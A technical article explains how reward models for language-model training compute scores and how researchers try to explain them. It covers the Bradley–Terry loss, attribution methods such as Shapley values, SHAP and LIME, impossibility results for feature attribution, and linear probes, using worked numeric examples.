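# Explaining reward model judgments with attributions, probes and sparse features

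## What a reward model computes and what would count as explaining a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which estimates how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to score the picked responses higher. Developers then train a language model to write responses that get higher scores. The procedure needs a reward model because a training run produces more responses than raters could read.

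A reward model gives a score without reasons, so a correct answer and a merely long one can both score 1.2. A language model trained against that score learns whatever it rewards, including things nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fairly harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI eventually traced the increase to a reward signal it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets in its audit, that signal scored outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same problem without them. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but mentions of the creatures increased at nearly the same relative rate outside it. Explaining the signal's scores before training would have taken much less work than tracing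 the problem across several model generations.

### From language model to reward model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, and a final layer, the unembedding, turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, removed that last layer from a version of GPT-3 and put a single-number output in its place. The replacement is the reward head. It is usually linear:

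r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers at the last token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The weights w define the reward direction, and the score changes only when h moves along that direction. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model, h has 4,096 entries, so whatever the network computes about a response can affect the score only through a weighted sum of those entries.

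The head is applied at the last token because these networks process text from left to right, so only that position can draw on the whole response. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other tokens. A reward model therefore doesn't provide scores for individual words. A word in the middle of a response affects the score only through what later computation carries to the last token.

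Training data consists of preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who had supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. The preference labels are therefore noisy, and some scores that look like mistakes will accurately reflect a labeler's preferences.

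The pretrained model that a reward model is built on also shapes its scores. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token response to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variants of "Love" scored highest with a reward model built on Google's Gemma, while "Freedom" scored highest with one built on Meta's Llama, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found the same split between the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any reward training. The reason for a score is therefore not always in the preference data.

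### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from pairs, the network needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the assumption that every item has some positive strength, and that item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e raised to a score, divide top and bottom by the first strength, and the probability becomes

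P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for one pair, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose a prompt asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and a reward model gives "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989" a score of 1.2 and "It came down in the late 1980s" a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater would prefer the dated answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater did prefer it and 1.31 if the rater picked the vague answer. In the second case, training pushes on the two scores nearly three times as hard, in the opposite direction. Once the preferred answer's score is 3 points higher than the other's, the predicted probability is 0.95 and the pair has little further effect on training.

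### Why only differences carry meaning

Add 100 to both scores. The responses now score 101.2 and 100.2, the difference is still 1.0, and neither the prediction nor the loss has moved. The amount can also vary from prompt to prompt. Let x be the prompt, y the response, and c(x) any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, and define new scores r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

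The scale has no such freedom. Doubling both scores doubles the gap, and the predicted preference rises from 0.73 to 0.88.

The constant also drops out of the next stage of training, which usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) shows that the best language model under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). Adding c(x) multiplies this quantity by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), for every response to that prompt, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift all scores before reinforcement learning so that their labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

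The constant does matter in one common use of reward models, filtering a dataset that spans many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, kept the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses, then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of reference responses to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of the main reward models tested, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop came from a model whose training used pairwise preferences. The offsets evidently held some information about which prompts had good responses, though the Bradley–Terry loss did not require them to.

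In the ordinary case, however, "why did this response score 1.2?" is a badly posed question, because some unknown part of the 1.2 is an offset that the raters' choices did not determine. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains preferences between two responses for this reason. Training does give meaning to the difference between two scores, so we can ask "why did this response score 1.0 more than that one?" The other response can be a real competitor or an edited copy of the first. The algebra is also simpler, since b cancels and leaves w · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)) to explain.

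### Activations, the residual stream and ablation

The list of numbers that a layer produces at one token is an activation, and h is simply the last of these. Current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts: an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token by itself. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so that at the last token

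h = initial embedding + the outputs of all attention parts + the outputs of all MLPs.

Because the head is linear, multiplying each term by w separately divides the score exactly among the parts of the network. In a model with 32 layers, the score is the sum of 64 contributions from the layers, one from the embedding, and the constant b. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library around this division. A normalization step before the head complicates it slightly, and Nadaf treats that step as part of w.

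A component's direct contribution to the score doesn't measure its importance, because later layers compute with what earlier layers wrote into the stream. Suppose an early layer contributes only 0.1 directly, but a later layer needs its output to detect an exact date in the response, and adds 0.9 when it detects one. Removing the early layer then lowers the score by 1.0. A direct contribution can also overstate importance. If a late layer contributes 0.5 but a neighboring layer makes up most of that when the late layer is removed, the score hardly changes.

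Ablation measures this second kind of quantity by setting a component's output to zero, running the network again on the same text and recording the change in the score. Activation patching is similar, but it substitutes the component's output on a different text. Contributions describe what made up the final sum on one run, but showing what the score depends on requires an experiment such as ablation.

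### What moved the score, what the model represents, what the score depends on

Discussions of interpretability often conflate three questions. One is which words in the response affected the score. Methods that divide the score among the words, such as Shapley values, address this question. For the Berlin Wall pair, they might attribute most of the gap to "9 November". But this doesn't show how the network used those words. The score could depend on their precision, their agreement with the historical record, or just the presence of digits.

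Another question is what the model represents, meaning which properties of the text can be recovered from its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation as its input. A reward model almost certainly represents the language of a response, because it was initialized from a language model that would have needed that information, but the language may not affect the score. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model makes no use of the probed property. In a reward model, if a property lies along some direction v in the final activation h, and w · v = 0, then moving h any distance along v leaves the score unchanged. The final activation has 4,096 dimensions and the head is sensitive to only one direction, so the activation can hold a lot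 of information that makes no difference to the score at that stage.

The remaining question is which internal quantities the score depends on. The candidates may be whole layers, directions in activation space, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions. We can test any candidate by changing it and seeing whether the score changes.

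### Two standards: faithfulness and scope

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) and its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They argue that human judgment can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell by inspection whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They consider the worst case to be a convincing but wrong explanation, such as one that persuades a judge to trust a prediction about reoffending.

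"Actual reasoning" is hard to check directly, so Madsen and colleagues use a more useful definition based on prediction. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly predicts how the score changes when someone changes the things it names. They add that the changes should be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. This is a real concern with text. For example, deleting "9 November" from the first response leaves "fell on 1989", and the score may drop because of the broken grammar. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

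A plausible explanation of a score may not be faithful. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, a capable general-purpose language model, to name behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the proposed behaviors both raised the score when added and lowered it when removed. Some of the failures may be due to clumsy rewriting, since it is hard to change only one aspect of a text. Still, most of the explanations failed a test that mainly checks whether the score moves in the right direction.

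The other standard is scope. A local explanation covers one judgment, while a global explanation gives a rule that holds over a stated range of prompts, ideally with its exceptions. OpenAI's goblin finding is global, and the 76.2% is roughly how often the rule held. But the figure came from comparing outputs that happened to contain the words with outputs that did not, so other differences between them could have contributed.

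An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. Suppose someone edits the Berlin Wall response and rescores it. Changing "on 9 November 1989" to "in 1989" lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.5, while changing it to "on 9 November 1987" leaves the score at 1.2. "The exact day added 0.7 to this response" is then faithful, but it is local, so we can't use it to predict the score of a recipe, a poem or even an answer to another history question. "This reward model prefers accurate answers to factual questions" is global, and most people would find it plausible, but it wrongly predicts that changing the year to 1987 would lower the score. A better candidate is that, on questions about dated events, a more specific date raises the score whether or not the date is right. To establish that, someone would have to make the same two edits on a few hundred such questions and count the exceptions.

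## Dividing a score among the words of a response

The most direct way to explain a score is to give each word of the response a share of it, called the word's attribution. Software usually displays the shares as colors behind the text, for example red for words that raised the score and blue for words that lowered it. The display is easy to read, but the shares depend on several choices that it doesn't show.

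Dividing a score among words is hard because one word's effect can depend on the others. Suppose a prompt asks how a film was, and a reward model gives the response "not bad" a score of +1.0. To measure what each word contributes, we can mask words, replacing them with a neutral filler such as a blank, and score the result. Suppose the response scores 0 with both words masked, −0.5 with only "not" visible, and −2.0 with only "bad" visible. Adding "bad" to the fully masked response then lowers the score by 2.0, but adding it to "not" raises the score by 1.5.

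### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, where several players must divide a payoff they earned jointly. Applied to text, his method reveals the words one at a time, each in its original position, and credits each word with the change in the score when it appears. It then averages each word's credits over all possible orders.

| Order of appearance | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
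|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | +3.0 | −2.0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +1.25 | −0.25 |

The averages add up to the score of +1.0. We can also calculate them another way. If the words acted separately, "not bad" would score −0.5 − 2.0 = −2.5. It scores +1.0, so combining them adds 3.5, and each word's Shapley value is its separate score plus half of that 3.5.

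For a response of n words, let v(S) be the score when only the words in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of word i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The formula contains only differences between scores, so the arbitrary offset drops out. What the values divide up is the gap between the response and its fully masked version.

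*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. First, the shares and the score of the fully masked text add up to the actual score. Second, words missing from the text get no share. Third, if a word adds at least as much to the score in one model as in another, whatever other words are visible, its share is at least as large in the first model. This third property is called consistency.

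This is a good argument for Shapley values if the shares have to add up, but it doesn't show that the shares predict anything. Someone who reads −0.25 under "bad" will probably conclude that the response would score higher without the word, but masking it lowers the score from +1.0 to −0.5.

### SHAP and its alternatives

Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring the response with every combination of words visible. A 20-word response has about a million combinations, and each further word doubles the number. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, estimates the values from a random sample of combinations. For each one, it masks the other words and scores the resulting text. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from a 1 for each visible word and a 0 for each masked word. Each word's coefficient is its estimated share of the score.

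The fit recovers Shapley values only if the texts have the right weights. A text with k of its n words visible gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. The formula gives infinite weight to the complete text and the fully masked one, so the fit has to match both exactly. Among ten-word responses, a text with one visible word counts 70 times as much as a text with five.

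In the film example, the best fit under these weights has coefficients of +1.25 and −0.25, as expected. It therefore predicts +1.25 for "not" alone and −0.25 for "bad" alone, but the actual scores were −0.5 and −2.0. Both predictions are off by 1.75, more than the whole score being explained, because no additive formula can describe two words that reverse each other's effect.

LIME is an older method that also fits a linear formula to masked texts. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave more weight to texts that resemble the original and limited the number of words in the explanation. The user decides how quickly the weight falls off with distance, and this choice can change the sign of a word's share. If we fit all four versions of "not bad" with equal weights, "bad" gets −0.25, but as the weight of the fully masked text shrinks toward zero, the share of "bad"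 rises toward +1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly nonlinear even close to the text, and suggested reporting how well the formula fits. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting procedure has its own sources of uncertainty.

Occlusion is a simpler method that masks one word of the full response at a time and records how far the score falls. It gives +3.0 to "not" and +1.5 to "bad". Each number correctly measures the effect of masking that one word, but they add up to 4.5 for a response that scored 1.0. Occlusion also misses words that can stand in for each other. If a response apologizes twice and the score needs only one apology, each apology gets zero.

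Gradients measure how fast the score changes as we nudge a word's embedding, the numbers that represent it. One backward pass yields the gradients for all words, so this takes far less compute than masking. But a response can't contain a slightly nudged word, and the gradient at "bad" may not predict how the score would change if we replaced it with "good". Integrated Gradients refines the method by adding up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, so that the words' shares sum to the difference between the two inputs' scores.

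Attention weights record how much each position in the text draws on every other position. The model already computes them, but they can't be negative, so they can't show that a word lowered the score. Researchers also dispute whether they explain anything. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main exchange. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention often correlates weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns can produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests explanations.

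### The choice of filler

Every masking method must replace a masked word with something. Suppose we switch from blanks to another filler, and "bad" alone now scores −1.0 instead of −2.0, while the other three scores stay the same. The Shapley value of "not" becomes (−0.5 + 2.0) / 2 = +0.75, and that of "bad" becomes (−1.0 + 1.5) / 2 = +0.25. The new filler has turned "bad" from blue to red by changing the score of one artificial text, even though the reward model, the response and the response's score are the same as before.

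Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey attribution methods and conclude that all of them rest on assumptions. For Shapley values, they find that the most consequential choice is often how to define an absent input. SHAP's definition averages over what the hidden words might have been, given the visible ones. This takes a lot of computation, so in practice people replace the hidden words with a fixed filler or with values drawn independently of the visible words.

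Shilpika and colleagues came closer to the definition in their work on ordinary language models. They averaged over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigned it in that position. For a masked word before "bad", that would mean averaging over "very bad", "really bad", "not bad" and so on. A reward model could sensibly score these texts. However, the share of "not" would then depend partly on how common "very bad" is in English, rather than only on the reward model.

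### What is different about reward models

The filler problem is worse for reward models than for many classifiers because reward models are trained on finished responses. The Bradley–Terry loss adjusts scores only for texts in the preference pairs, which rarely include responses with missing words, so the score of "The Berlin ___ ___ on 9 ___ 1989" is whatever the network happens to produce. Shapley values for a long response depend almost entirely on the scores of such incomplete texts.

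The prompt should also stay intact. If we mask words in it, the prompt's offset no longer cancels, and the changes in the score mix the prompt's effect with that of the response's words. Masking also changes the task, since removing "not" from "Do not mention the price" could turn it into a request to mention the price.

Attributions can explain the scores of two responses separately, but a preference depends on how the two compare. The earlier answers about the Berlin Wall scored 1.2 and 0.2. Suppose their fully masked versions score −0.5 and −1.0, perhaps because one has more blanks than the other. The shares in the dated answer then add up to 1.7 and those in the vague answer to 1.2. These totals differ by 0.5, but the scores differ by 1.0. The remaining 0.5 comes from the blanks and isn't assigned to any word. Using the same empty response as the reference for both would make the shares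 account for the whole gap. We still wouldn't know which word in "It came down in the late 1980s" to compare with "9 November", because the two responses have no matching words. Comparing a response with an edited copy of itself avoids this problem, since most of the words match.

The last token tends to get credit simply because the reward head reads the score there. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, noticed that nearly all of their attribution schemes gave weight to the end-of-response token in one example. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, show an example in which attention gives much of the credit for a film review to its final period, although a period is rarely why people like a review.

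### Word shares as training rewards

So far, researchers have divided reward model scores among words mainly to speed up training, and only secondarily to explain the scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model gets one score at the end of a response that may be hundreds of tokens long, and training must identify by trial and error which tokens contributed to it. Giving each token its share of the score when it appears might make this easier.

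Koo and colleagues tried this with SHAP, LIME and attention. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, both preference datasets. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, with a correction for length. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

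| Reward during training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score at the end | 48.7 | 57.64 |
| Attention shares | 51.40 | 61.40 |
| SHAP shares | 53.95 | 53.81 |
| LIME shares | 54.36 | 59.20 |

SHAP beat the plain score by about 5 points on one dataset and lost by about 4 on the other. Attention, the method least justified as an explanation, did best on UltraFeedback. Koo and colleagues then used an automated search to choose the weight for each kind of share. SHAP and LIME together reached 64.82% on UltraFeedback, but adding attention lowered this to 59.64%. They suspect that 25 search trials were too few for that many weights.

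The language model in this setup receives shares derived from SHAP values, rather than the values themselves. Koo and colleagues first pass the values through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so that the shares are positive and sum to one. They then multiply the shares by the score. For "not bad", the values +1.25 and −0.25 become 0.82 and 0.18. With a score of +1.0, "bad" receives a reward of +0.18 even though its Shapley value was negative. The softmax keeps the ranking of the words but loses the distinction between words that helped and words that hurt.

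When the score is negative, the formula gives the largest penalty to the word with the highest Shapley value. Suppose a two-word response scores −1.5, with Shapley values of −2.0 and +0.5. The softmax gives the words weights of 0.08 and 0.92. Multiplying by −1.5 gives a reward of −0.11 to the word that lowered the score and −1.39 to the word that raised it. Whether a score is negative is also partly arbitrary, because training a reward model does not fix the offset of its scores.

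SCAR avoids this by using the Shapley values directly, signs included. Cao and colleagues divide the response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. They keep the prompt fixed, replace omitted units with empty spaces, and reward the language model with each unit's share of the score when it completes that unit. To save computation, they approximate the Shapley values with Owen values, which group neighboring units and keep every other group whole while dividing credit within one group. The number of scorings then grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially. Larger units save far more computation. On a summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens and 7 with phrases, for about the same reward.

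Cao and colleagues define the value of the empty text as 0 without scoring it. If the reward model would give an empty response −3, using 0 instead lowers the share of each of the n units by 3/n. A mildly helpful phrase could then get a negative share.

The experiments tested SCAR on writing positive film reviews (IMDB), summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following instructions (HH-RLHF). The table gives average reward scores on held-out prompts. A sentiment classifier provided the reward for the film reviews, and scores are not comparable across the three tasks.

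| How the score reaches the tokens | IMDB | TL;DR | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 6.86 | 1.60 | 6.93 |
| Evenly over all tokens | 7.73 | 1.68 | 6.17 |
| SCAR | 9.27 | 4.35 | 7.31 |

Language models acting as judges also preferred SCAR's output to that of standard training, in 61.2% of comparisons for summaries and 56.3% for instructions.

Training on the shares works, but this doesn't show that the shares are right. The best evidence is that an even split, which contains no information about which words mattered, beat the plain score on two of the three tasks. Some of the benefit evidently comes from receiving rewards earlier. Both groups also prove that their method doesn't change which language model is best, but the proof in *SCAR* depends only on the shares of each response adding up to its original score, so it would also hold for a random division with the same total.

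SCAR beat the even split on all three tasks, by a wide margin on TL;DR, so its shares probably contain real information about where the score came from. That is a weaker property than faithfulness. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a review calls some scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" before praising the story as powerful and moving. "Moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" gets +2.2, as expected, but "sit" gets −1.8 and "disturbing" only −0.5. The classifier may react to "sit", or the blanks around the word may have produced an odd score. The negative sign on the phrase would help training in either case, and we could find out which explanation is right only by rewording the review and scoring it again.

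Several newer methods get each token's share of the score from gradients, which takes much less computation. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how the score would change if a padding token replaced each token. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does something similar with a judge model's verdict and also applies a softmax. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's gradient to decide how strongly each token should count in an update. In all four settings tested, this method outperformed GRPO, a standard method that treats all tokens alike. These results, too, measure how well training went.

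### Maps suggest, edits test

Researchers used attribution maps to study learned reward functions before reward models for language became common. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in simple games and then mapped which pixels the predictions depended on. They believed this was the first application of neural network interpretability to reward functions.

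In one game, an agent moves around a grid and earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which sits in one of two corners. The network's input is a pair of images showing the grid before and after each move. To compute the reward properly, it should find the goal in the earlier image and check whether the agent covers it in the later one. The gradients were large only in the later image, so the network couldn't be doing this. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned a shortcut: output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 otherwise. This gives the right answer in normal play because the agent covers the block on reaching it.

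They then built images by hand to check. The network output about 1 when there was no goal block, even though the agent had reached nothing. It output about 0 when there were two goal blocks and the agent had just reached one of them, and a negative number when there were many blocks. Michaud and colleagues recommend using maps to generate hypotheses and constructed inputs to test them. They also tried Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, but both performed poorly in their setting.

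A map also highlights anything that changes the reward, even though many of those changes make little difference to what an agent learns. In the same study, the map for the game Seaquest showed that the network relied on the on-screen score display. As expected from the map, removing the display made the network's predictions much noisier, but an agent trained on them still did fairly well, earning 540 points compared with 712 when the display was visible.

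Researchers have often drawn conclusions from saliency maps without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 such claims about game-playing agents and found further experimental evidence for only 3. One popular belief was that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, since the maps highlight the area around the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel to the other side, the highlighted area did not move with it.

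An attribution map can still be very useful if someone checks it. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and that 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. This count established the problem, but they might not have thought to make it without LIME.

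### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a large class of attribution methods, these failures are inherent in the methods and not just the result of careless use. The paper considers someone who wants to know, from the attributions alone, how a model's output would change if one input changed slightly.

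Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline inputs. Linear means that if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
- The input can take more than a few values, and the baseline includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
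- The family of possible models is rich enough to behave in one way near the input and in almost any piecewise-linear way elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

The theorem applies to any two rival hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input, for instance that the output rises with the input or that it falls. No rule for choosing between them from the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case over the possible models, a rule's rate of correct detections and its rate of correct rejections add up to at most 1, which a coin flip achieves.

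The proof is easy to follow for a model with one input, where the share is the output at the actual input minus the average output over the baseline. However the model behaves near the actual input, you can change its behavior far away to move the baseline average until the share equals any number you choose. You therefore can't infer the nearby behavior from the share.

The same weakness appears in "not bad", although the theorem itself doesn't apply because words that are only present or absent take too few values. Masking "bad" in the full response lowers the score by 1.5, regardless of what "bad" scores on its own. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of 1.5 and its score on its own, so it can be any number. If "bad" alone scores −1.5, its Shapley value is zero, and the map shows no color under "bad" even though removing it would turn a positive score into a negative one.

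Networks trained on real data may not be worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The results for reward models could be different, since these networks were small and none processed text. But there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better, because a reward model is a far more complex function and each position in a response can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens.

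*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable across retraining and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that rely on the inputs differently. The ranking would have to match each of these models while staying the same across all of them. Two equally accurate reward models could easily rely on length, formatting and level of detail in different proportions, because these features tend to go together in responses.

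None of this makes explanation impossible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients answer questions about sufficiently small changes perfectly, and they note that most methods work on linear models. They also give a general alternative, which is to decide exactly what you want to know and then query the model until you know it. Suppose the question is whether an output moves by more than ε when one input changes by up to δ, and that the output can't change faster than L times the input. Testing n random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with probability at least

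1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries detect the sensitivity 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% requires about 20,000 queries.

Each query to a reward model scores one response. SHAP uses hundreds or thousands of queries on masked texts for each explanation, and those queries could instead score complete responses that differ in the respect we care about. To find out whether a reward model checks dates, it makes more sense to score the Berlin Wall answer with twenty different dates than with two thousand different sets of words masked.

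## Linear probes: what a reward model represents and what it uses

Scoring edited responses shows which changes to a text move the score, but not how the network computes the score from the text. Linear probes examine the steps in between. They take little compute to train and are often very accurate, which makes it easy to forget that a model can represent a property without using it. This can happen even in a model whose activations have only two entries.

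### Training a probe

To train a probe for politeness, we run the reward model on a few hundred responses, save the activation h for each one, and label each response as polite or not. The probe estimates

P(polite) = σ(u · h + c)

where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model, u is a list of weights as long as h, and c is a constant. Training adjusts u and c to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the reward model alone. If the probe then labels new responses correctly, politeness is linearly readable from that layer.

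Preference pairs allow a variant that works on differences between activations:

P(first response is the chosen one) = σ(u · (h₁ − h₂))

This version has no constant term, so swapping the two responses exactly reverses the prediction. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, used such probes on language models before and after six kinds of preference training. Changes in how easily preferences could be read from a model did not always match changes in its behavior. Direct preference optimization made preferences harder to read from Llama-3.2-3B, but the model's average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, rose slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45.

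Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, points out that a difference probe can't detect a comparison that neither response contains on its own, because u · (h₁ − h₂) equals u · h₁ − u · h₂. The probe scores each response separately and subtracts. A reward head does the same under the Bradley–Terry loss, but reward training also changes the network beneath the head, while a probe uses fixed activations.

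### Concept directions

A concept direction requires even less training. We take texts with a property and texts without it, average the activations in each group, and subtract. If m₊ and m₋ are the two averages, the direction is

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

where the double bars denote a vector's length, so v has length 1. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used this method to find a direction for uncertainty. Their positive examples began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and their negative examples gave the same answer directly.

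Researchers usually compare a concept direction v with the reward direction w by taking the cosine of the angle between them, cos(v, w) = (w · v) / ‖w‖. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size.

### Quality and politeness in two dimensions

A hypothetical reward model has a final activation with two entries, the first for quality and the second for politeness. The reward direction is w = (1, 0), so the score equals the first entry. The output of a probe with u = (0, 4) and c = 0 depends only on the second.

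| Response | Activation | Score | Probe's probability of "polite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.98 |
| Correct and blunt | (2, −1) | 2 | 0.02 |
| Wrong and polite | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Wrong and blunt | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.02 |

The probe classifies every response correctly and with high confidence. But making a response politer changes only the second entry, which doesn't affect the score, so the model represents politeness without using it.

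We can be this sure only because the example concerns the final activation. At an earlier layer, a direction perpendicular to w can still strongly affect the reward, because later layers may convert it into a component along w.

Concept directions have another problem when the contrasting texts differ in more than one way. Say we collect four polite responses, of which three are correct, and four blunt ones, of which one is correct. The polite responses average (1.5, 1) and the blunt ones (0.5, −1). The difference is (1, 2), which gives v = (0.45, 0.89) and a cosine of 0.45 with the reward direction. Adding v to an activation also raises the score by 0.45. Someone who saw these two numbers would probably conclude that the model rewards politeness, although politeness has no effect on the score. The politeness direction is partly a quality direction because more of the polite responses were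 correct.

Matched texts fix this. If every polite response is a rewrite of a blunt one with the same content, the average difference is (0, 2), v is (0, 1), and the cosine is zero. In practice it is hard to rewrite a text so that only one property changes.

### Random labels, separate pairs and removal

If activations have 4,096 entries, a linear probe can perfectly separate any 4,097 of them, whatever labels we assign, unless the activations line up in some special way. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore not evidence that the activations represent the label. Accuracy on new examples can also mislead if those examples resemble the training examples in some irrelevant way.

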